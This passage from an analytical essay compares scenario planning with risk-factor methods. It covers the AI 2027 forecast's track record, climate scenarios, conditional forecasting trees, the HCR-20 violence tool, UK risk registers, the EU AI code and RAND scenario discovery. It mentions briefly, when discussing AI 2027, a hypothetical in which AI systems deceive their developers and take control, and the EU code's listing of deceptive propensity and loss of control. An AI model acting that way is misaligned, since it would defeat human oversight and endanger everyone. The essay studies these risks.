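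When the project graded the scenario again in August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the overall pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. Faster progress may not explain the whole increase, because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had dropped some older predictions from the evaluation, including the programming test, which was one of the clearest misses. They also thought the story's account of mid-2026 was "more of a miss" than the part before it. In the story, the Chinese government has by then brought together and prioritised the country's AI projects, but they saw no sign of this.

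Outsiders have judged the scenario's accuracy differently. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the programming prediction remarkably close, because one model scored 82 per cent at the end of September. It also put the best August score at 80 per cent, not 74.5. Naam raises a more serious problem in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than in tests. At OpenAI, the length of task it can complete 80 per cent of the time has also grown much more slowly since June than the scenario predicted.

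So far, all of these grades concern the early part of the story, which mostly extends trends visible in 2025. A correct prediction about revenue is weak evidence about whether AI systems would deceive their developers and take control, which is the part that matters most for existential risk. Still, nobody could have measured the pace if the authors had written only that progress would be fast.

### When readers take one path for a forecast

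The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic, calls the AI 2027 scenario a work of fiction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeats his earlier judgement that there is "probably some very small probability" of events going exactly as described. The same is true of every detailed scenario, and we can infer little from it about the chance of something similar happening.

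Marcus's complaint about the scenario's influence is stronger. Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario, and by Marcus's account, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan reacted as if he had been misled when Kokotajlo later pushed back his expected date for human-level AI. Marcus took the new date as a sign that such AI would not arrive this decade, a conclusion that now looks premature. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated that at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers by mid-2027.

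*AI 2027* did warn that it depicted "one of many possible futures". In November 2025 its authors added that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Someone who gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less may still think it 70 per cent likely that the event will come later. Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* thinking of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

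However, readers could reasonably take the story for a forecast. Its title is a date, and the same page calls it the authors' "best guess" and gives their goal as predictive accuracy. The AI Futures Project says that becoming too attached to one scenario may be the biggest risk of writing one. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) also warns that people are more likely to anchor on a first estimate when they plan around a single scenario.

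The AI Futures Project's remedy is to write more scenarios with different starting points and to label their purpose. For example, its *AI 2040* describes what the project thinks governments should do, and the project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Planners can also test whether a policy would still work if superintelligence arrived earlier or later than they expect. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

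### Probabilities for climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for about 25 years over whether to tell readers how likely their scenarios are. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of future emissions and gave none of them a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year. He argued that governments need to know how likely dangerous warming is to decide how much to spend on avoiding it. If experts didn't provide probabilities, he warned, other people would make up their own, and some might treat every scenario as equally likely.

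Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. Natural scientists can often estimate a probability by repeating an experiment, but nobody can do that with the world economy. Grübler and Nakićenović worried that probabilities would hide real uncertainty behind expert opinion.

Their point about repetition is not decisive, because a probability can also express a degree of confidence, as it does for Kaplan and Garrick. Their point about choice is better, because a government deciding whether to tax carbon shouldn't treat its own decision as a matter of chance. But it could still ask how likely each level of emissions would be with and without the tax, which would give Schneider most of what he wanted.

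The later use of RCP8.5 suggests that Schneider was right about how people use scenarios without probabilities. RCP8.5 was the highest of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2010. Its developers intended it as a high-end case in a world without climate policy, but many studies called it "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading, partly because the pathway required about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Other researchers defended the pathway, arguing that total emissions up to then had closely matched it and that it was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century.

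The IPCC's 2021 report used five main scenarios from a newer family, the Shared Socio-economic Pathways, which combine broad stories about society with detailed modelling, according to the think tank CFG. The report gave the scenarios no probabilities, but noted that recent changes in energy made the highest emissions unlikely. Modellers have since designed another set for the next generation of climate models, and its highest pathway has lower emissions. A city planning a sea wall can still use the old highest pathway as a severe test, but it shouldn't present the resulting damage as what will happen if policies stay the same.

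## How forecasters and other professions combine the two

Schneider and his opponents disagreed about whether to give whole scenarios probabilities. Some forecasters instead give probabilities to smaller events that would show which scenario the world is moving towards. Clinicians, governments, AI companies and water planners have their own ways of combining scenarios with risk factors. Researchers have tested some parts of these procedures far better than others.

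### Short-term questions from long-term scenarios

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock 2021, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020) describes a procedure that starts with ordinary scenario planning. Planners work backwards from each imagined future, asking what would have had to happen to produce it. They then turn the early events in each story into questions that will have an answer within a year or two. Forecasters estimate the probabilities of the possible answers, and the planners use the forecasts and the eventual answers to judge which future is becoming more likely.

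The questions are short-term because forecasts are less accurate over longer periods. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) notes that in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, both specialists and generalists became less accurate the further ahead they forecast. That study had no data on whether forecasting beyond three to five years is futile.

Suppose a foreign ministry has written three scenarios: cooperation between the great powers, long armed rivalry, and open war. It asks whether two rivals will renew an arms treaty next year. The figures in the table are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from the others using Bayes' theorem.

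| Future | Probability now | Chance of renewal on the way to this future | Probability if they renew | Probability if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation | 30% | 80% | 65% | 10% |
| Armed rivalry | 60% | 20% | 32% | 76% |
| Open war | 10% | 10% | 3% | 14% |

These figures imply a 37 per cent chance of renewal. If forecasters with a good record put it at 60 per cent, the ministry has reason to raise its probability of cooperation from 30 to about 43 per cent before anyone signs.

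Here the forecasters take their questions from the scenarios, and many of the questions measure a risk factor, hostility between the two governments. The weak point is the column about the chance of renewal on the way to each future, because forecasters can build up a record on treaties but not on how treaties relate to the state of the world decades later. The calculation also works only if the futures exclude one another and together cover every possibility, and scenario planners don't usually write them that way.

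Metaculus' *AI risk and policy forecasts* describes a two-day workshop in which professional forecasters and subject experts used scenario planning and forecasting to evaluate policies for reducing AI risk. The workshop shows that the two methods can be used in one exercise, but not that combining them improved the policies.

### Conditional trees

A ministry could easily choose a question that has little to do with the futures it cares about. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) of a way to find better questions. The long-term question in the test was whether AI would cause the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

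They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom were worried about AI, and three superforecasters who were less worried. In a typical interview, the expert gave a probability of extinction and then described a path towards it. The path began with an event that might happen by about 2030 and would make extinction more likely, followed by a later event that would make it more likely still, and usually a third. The expert had to consider each event at least 10 per cent likely, in some cases assuming the earlier ones had happened. Each interview therefore produced a very short scenario. A team of writers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.

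McCaslin and colleagues then estimated each question's "value of information", which is how much the answer would change someone's estimate of extinction risk on average. A question scores low if the event would change the estimate enormously but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would change nothing. They expressed the value as the percentage of uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove. To save time, eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and later about 20 minutes on each of a much smaller set.

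Seven of them also considered combinations of events. One combination joined two events:

- Experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction are possible, and will soon be practical to make at fairly low cost.
- AI systems kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat.

On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.82 per cent chance that both would happen. Their estimate of extinction from AI was 0.94 per cent overall, but 6.21 per cent if both events happened, which is 6.6 times as high. To find how much of the total risk lies on this branch, we multiply:

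2.82% × 6.21% ≈ 0.175%

So almost a fifth of the superforecasters' total risk comes from futures in which both events happen, which they consider less than 3 per cent likely. The remaining 0.765 percentage points are spread over the other 97.18 per cent of futures, so the risk is about 0.79 per cent if at least one event doesn't happen. Seeing both events would raise the estimate by more than five percentage points, while learning that they won't both happen would lower it by only 0.15.

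The branches of a tree exclude one another, so their shares of the risk can be added, like those of the rows in Kaplan and Garrick's list. But the tree doesn't show how much a risk factor contributes, because McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links to be causal. For example, if the experts on pathogens never met, the first event couldn't happen, but the pathogens would be just as dangerous.

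A few of the questions concerned broad conditions like those on Baumann's and Ord's lists. One asked whether charitable giving would fall dramatically in the United States, corruption would rise dramatically there or in Europe, or autocracy would spread dramatically worldwide. On average, a yes would leave the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk unchanged and slightly lower that of the concerned experts. A question about an AI arms race would change the estimates little more. This is weak evidence against the importance of these factors, at least for extinction caused by AI, because only four to eight people in each group answered and each question combined several conditions.

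### How well the trees work

In the main result supporting the trees, their questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison favoured the trees because the popular questions were not written to predict extinction, and because the superforecasters who rated both sets had already helped to choose the tree questions by nearly the same measure.

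Averages over so few people can also mislead. The question for 2030 that superforecasters rated highest was whether AI systems would stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, among other things. On average, a yes would multiply their estimate of the chance of extinction by 13. But almost all of this came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance and said it would raise their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Three of the others said it would make no difference.

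The superforecasters' overall estimate also changed, from about 0.25 per cent in July 2023 to 0.94 per cent when they worked through the combinations in early 2024. Two people caused the rise, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have changed their minds. If it was the exercise, the rise is the unpacking effect that support theory predicts.

Forecasters also committed the conjunction fallacy, often initially rating an event and extinction together as more likely than extinction alone. The survey software checked for this and prompted them to revise their answers.

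FRI has since opened some of the questions to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where people can forecast extinction together with four of the most informative earlier events. After 2030, researchers can ask the original forecasters whether they changed their estimates as they had expected to. That will test how well people predict their own reactions, but not whether the reactions were right.

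### Factors, scenarios and plans for one patient

Clinicians who assess violent offenders have a more settled procedure. The Historical Clinical Risk Management-20 (HCR-20) is a set of guidelines for judging whether a person will be violent and what to do about it. According to Gunenc (2025), its second version became the most widely used tool of its kind across five continents. The third version, from 2013, added steps for writing scenarios and planning how to manage the risk, and assessors now work through seven steps.

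1. Gather information from records and interviews.
2. Judge which of 20 listed risk factors are present. Ten concern the person's history, such as earlier violence. Five concern recent problems, such as symptoms of mental illness, and five concern future circumstances, such as housing.
3. Judge how relevant each factor is to this person's violence.
4. Explain how the relevant factors work together, which clinicians call a formulation.
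5. Write scenarios of violence that the person might commit.
6. Plan how to prevent them.
7. Give an overall judgement, including how urgent the case is and how serious the harm might be.

Suppose a man once attacked his brother after stopping his medication and starting to drink. In one scenario, he leaves hospital, moves back in with his brother, stops the medication again, and a quarrel about money turns violent. In another, he lives in a hostel, becomes convinced that a stranger is following him, and attacks the stranger. Both scenarios give the team a reason to check that he takes his medication. Finding him somewhere else to live would help in the first but might bring about the second. The team couldn't tell which housing was dangerous from a list of factors that only showed that housing mattered.

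The list also makes the assessor less likely to build every scenario around the most memorable detail in the file, because she has to consider all 20 factors before she writes anything.

### What researchers have tested in the HCR-20

Researchers have studied the factor ratings extensively. The publisher's outline, Hogrefe's *Assessing risk for violence version 3*, lists more than 200 evaluations of the second version. For the third version, a study of 387 patients discharged from secure hospitals in England and Wales found scores of about 0.7 for predicting violence over the following year, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. That is clearly better than the 0.58 for known suicide risk factors, but still far from certain for any one patient. *Predictive validity of the HCR-20V3* (Brookstein, Daffern and colleagues, 2020) compared the two versions in 100 Australian forensic patients and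 examined the new ratings of relevance.

Ratings also go out of date. In *The predictive validity and temporal characteristics of the HCR-20v3 for inpatient violence*, an international study of patients in secure hospitals, Picchioni, Ruiz and colleagues advise repeating the assessment every six months. If one person's risk factors need checking that often, analysts should be cautious about assuming that the present level of international tension will last.

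The scenario step has had almost no testing. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, a review of 206 papers, found 21 studies of the third version. Eighteen examined whether risk factors were present, and none examined scenario planning or management. Studies of the second version didn't reflect practice much better, since 92 per cent relied on adding up the ratings into a score.

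There is a little evidence about the formulation, which links the factors to the scenarios. Palo Alto University's *Do Risk Formulations Differ Depending on which Version of the HCR-20* summarises a study that found formulations were of middling quality, slightly better with the third version than with the second, and not necessarily better when longer. A better formulation doesn't necessarily lead to less violence. Tarpey (2021) reviewed the research on formulation in forensic settings and found few studies, with weak methods.

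The scenario step is hard to test by checking whether the scenarios come true. If the team reads the story about the brother and finds the man another home, the scenario will look like a failed prediction even though it helped prevent violence. Researchers could instead randomly assign some hospital teams to write scenarios and others to go straight from the formulation to the plan, then compare how much violence followed. This is feasible because there are many patients and the results come within months. The scenario step therefore lacks evidence partly because of what researchers have chosen to study, whereas existential risk has no cases to compare.

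### Britain's two documents

The British government describes sudden events and slow conditions in separate documents. The *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026) covers acute risks, which are events such as floods and terrorist attacks that need an emergency response. It is the public version of a classified assessment. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

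Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, then score its likelihood and impact. They estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for deliberate threats, which change faster. They score impact from 1 to 5 based on the scenario's most severe effects in areas such as human welfare, the economy and essential services. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a similar method for threats to health.

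According to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), every risk gets a worst case so that officials don't compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Each likelihood applies to the scenario, not to the whole hazard. For example, the guide puts the chance of a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill at 5 to 25 per cent in five years, and some kind of pandemic must be at least as likely. The register is therefore a list of test cases, and its probabilities don't add up to the country's total risk.

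Covid-19 exposed a danger of this approach. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) acknowledges that the government's worst case for a pandemic had assumed influenza. Stockpiled influenza drugs are little use against a coronavirus, though spare hospital beds help in either kind of pandemic. Officials have since widened their planning to cover five routes of disease transmission and have run the country's largest pandemic exercise. They also prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. Avin and colleagues applied the same reasoning to food that grows without sunlight.

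### Slow conditions in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government published its first assessment of chronic risks, which develop slowly, in July 2025. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists 26 of them, including climate change, disinformation, skills shortages and reliance on global supply chains, though the assessment of one, end-to-end encryption, is under review. Chronic risks cause harm directly and make acute risks more likely or more serious, so most of them are also risk factors. The government decided that its usual method of scoring likelihood and impact was less effective for conditions that last for years and affect many systems at once.

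Instead, it suggests that organisations build scenarios from the list in five steps. A group chooses several chronic risks, writes short stories about how they might combine, and keeps the most challenging one. It then works out the consequences over 20 years or more, thinks of ways to reduce the harm or benefit from the change, and picks the top three of these. In the government's example, AI makes ransomware more dangerous and firms try to hire more people to defend themselves, but a skills shortage leaves many firms exposed.

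The government recommends choosing the risks at random if there is time. This is an easy way to look for unlisted scenarios. Twenty-six risks can form 2,600 groups of three, and people who choose for themselves will probably keep returning to the few combinations they already worry about. Random choice doesn't help with a risk that isn't on the list.

The two documents are also connected, because each time the government updates the register, the officials responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks affect it. For heatwaves, this would mean explaining how climate change makes them more frequent, and perhaps how an ageing population makes them deadlier.

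This division of work is sensible, but it doesn't show how much risk each condition contributes. A minister choosing whether to fund skills or supply chains would still need an estimate of how much each would reduce the acute risks. She would also have to avoid counting heat deaths under both heatwaves and climate change. It is too early to judge whether linking the documents improves decisions, since the 2026 register is the first since the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

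In his foreword to the analysis, the minister Pat McFadden wrote that underinvestment in public services and a failure to address inequality had made Covid-19 worse in Britain. This was a convenient claim for a Labour minister after 14 years of Conservative-led government. It also illustrates how easily people can attribute a disaster to whatever slow conditions they already wanted to change.

### Risk sources and scenarios in the EU's code for AI

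The European Union asks the companies behind the most advanced AI models to use both methods. Its AI Act requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms that such models could cause across society. In July 2025 the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose chapter on safety and security describes how a company can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act's mandatory duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026.

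A company that follows the chapter first lists risks that its model might pose. It then considers each risk's nature and sources, and decides which risks are systemic. It must always count four as systemic: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

The sources are risk factors that belong to the model or its surroundings. The code groups them into capabilities (such as writing malicious software), propensities (such as a tendency to deceive), and a broader group that includes the tools a model can use and how many people have access to it. For each systemic risk, the company also writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then gathers evidence, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

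Suppose an AI company is worried that its model could help someone make biological weapons. Knowledge of virology contributes to that risk, but a high score on a virology exam doesn't show how much danger the model adds. A scenario might describe a person with little training who asks the model to plan an experiment, buys materials, fails, and asks what went wrong. This suggests it would be more useful to test whether the model helps novices correct mistakes in a laboratory. If it does, the company could also see where to intervene, for example by blocking such requests or restricting who can make them.

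The code leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the company's judgement. This is reasonable, because the right number depends on the model, but a company could write only scenarios in which its safeguards work. The list of sources provides a partial check. For example, if a model can act without supervision for days and no scenario involves this, a regulator can ask why.

Outsiders have little evidence about whether companies do this well, because companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and at most have to publish summaries. Even a complete set of reports would mainly show whether companies had followed the procedure. The AI Office could test the scenarios themselves by counting how many later incidents involved a path that the company had described.

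### Searching for scenarios with a computer

In all these procedures, somebody has to think of the scenarios. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called scenario discovery, which uses a computer to help find them. It is for planners who have a model of their problem but can't agree how likely different conditions are. They choose a plan, run the model hundreds or thousands of times under different conditions, mark the runs in which the plan fails, and look for what those runs have in common.

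Suppose a country grows half its food and imports the other half, and keeps a reserve equal to 45 per cent of a year's food. The plan fails if the food lost from harvests and imports together exceeds the reserve. An analyst thinks harvests could fall by anything from 0 to 40 per cent, and imports by anything from 0 to 100 per cent. She also varies the price of oil, which doesn't affect the outcome in this example. She runs the model 1,000 times with values spread evenly over these ranges, and the plan fails in 300 runs.

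A common way to search the results is the patient rule induction method, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

1. Start with a "box" that contains all the runs. Here the plan fails in 30 per cent of them.
2. Try cutting off a thin slice, such as 5 per cent of the runs, from the top or bottom of each range. Removing the 50 runs with the smallest fall in imports removes no failures, so the plan now fails in 300 of 950 runs, or 31.6 per cent. Removing the 50 runs with the smallest harvest losses gives 31.0 per cent. Removing runs by the price of oil leaves the figure at about 30 per cent.
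3. Make the cut that raises the percentage most, and repeat with the smaller box.
4. Compare the boxes along the way and choose one.

The table shows some of the boxes this search would produce, with small rounding errors. "Coverage" is the share of all failures that a box contains, and "density" is the share of a box's runs that fail.

| Conditions that define the box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
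| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 30% |
| Imports fall by more than 50% | 500 | 300 | 100% | 60% |
| Imports fall by more than 65%, harvests by more than 5% | 306 | 256 | 85% | 84% |
| Imports fall by more than 75%, harvests by more than 15% | 156 | 156 | 52% | 100% |

The analyst has to trade coverage against density. The plan always fails under the conditions in the last box, but that box leaves out almost half the failures. She might choose the box above it, which contains most of the failures and is still simple enough to explain to a minister. Lempert and his colleagues call such a box a scenario, but it is only a combination of conditions, so someone still has to write the sequence of events that could produce them, such as a drought abroad followed by export bans.

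The method therefore goes from factors to scenarios and finds factors that matter in combination. The importance measures that nuclear engineers use mostly rank one component at a time, whereas the box shows that the reserve is in trouble when imports collapse and the harvest is also poor. The search also shows which factors ministers can ignore for this decision, such as the price of oil.

The planners can then change the plan and repeat the search. Increasing the reserve to 55 per cent of a year's food would reduce the failures from 300 to about 112. The planners can compare the cost of the extra grain with the cost of an agreement that keeps imports flowing, without first deciding how likely a trade collapse is.

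RAND researchers have used the method on real decisions, including a long-term plan by the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California. They found that the plan would become very expensive if three things happened together: much less rain fell, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less water seeped into the region's underground reserves. The agency could watch for these conditions and prepare extra measures in case they appeared.

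The results depend on the model and the choice of ranges. In the food example, the analyst spread the runs evenly rather than according to how likely each condition is, so the 30 per cent of runs that fail can't be read as a 30 per cent chance of famine. If she had capped the fall in imports at 50 per cent, the plan would never have failed. The boxes can also hide the real cause. In this model the plan fails when the sum of the two losses is too large, which a box with straight sides can't represent. The chosen box misses 44 failures, including cases where harvests are almost normal but imports nearly stop.

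For existential risks, the larger difficulty is that nobody has a trustworthy model of such questions as whether survivors would rebuild a civilisation. Running a model also can't reveal a condition that the model leaves out. A million runs of a nuclear war model in 1975 would not have revealed nuclear winter unless somebody had thought to include the smoke.
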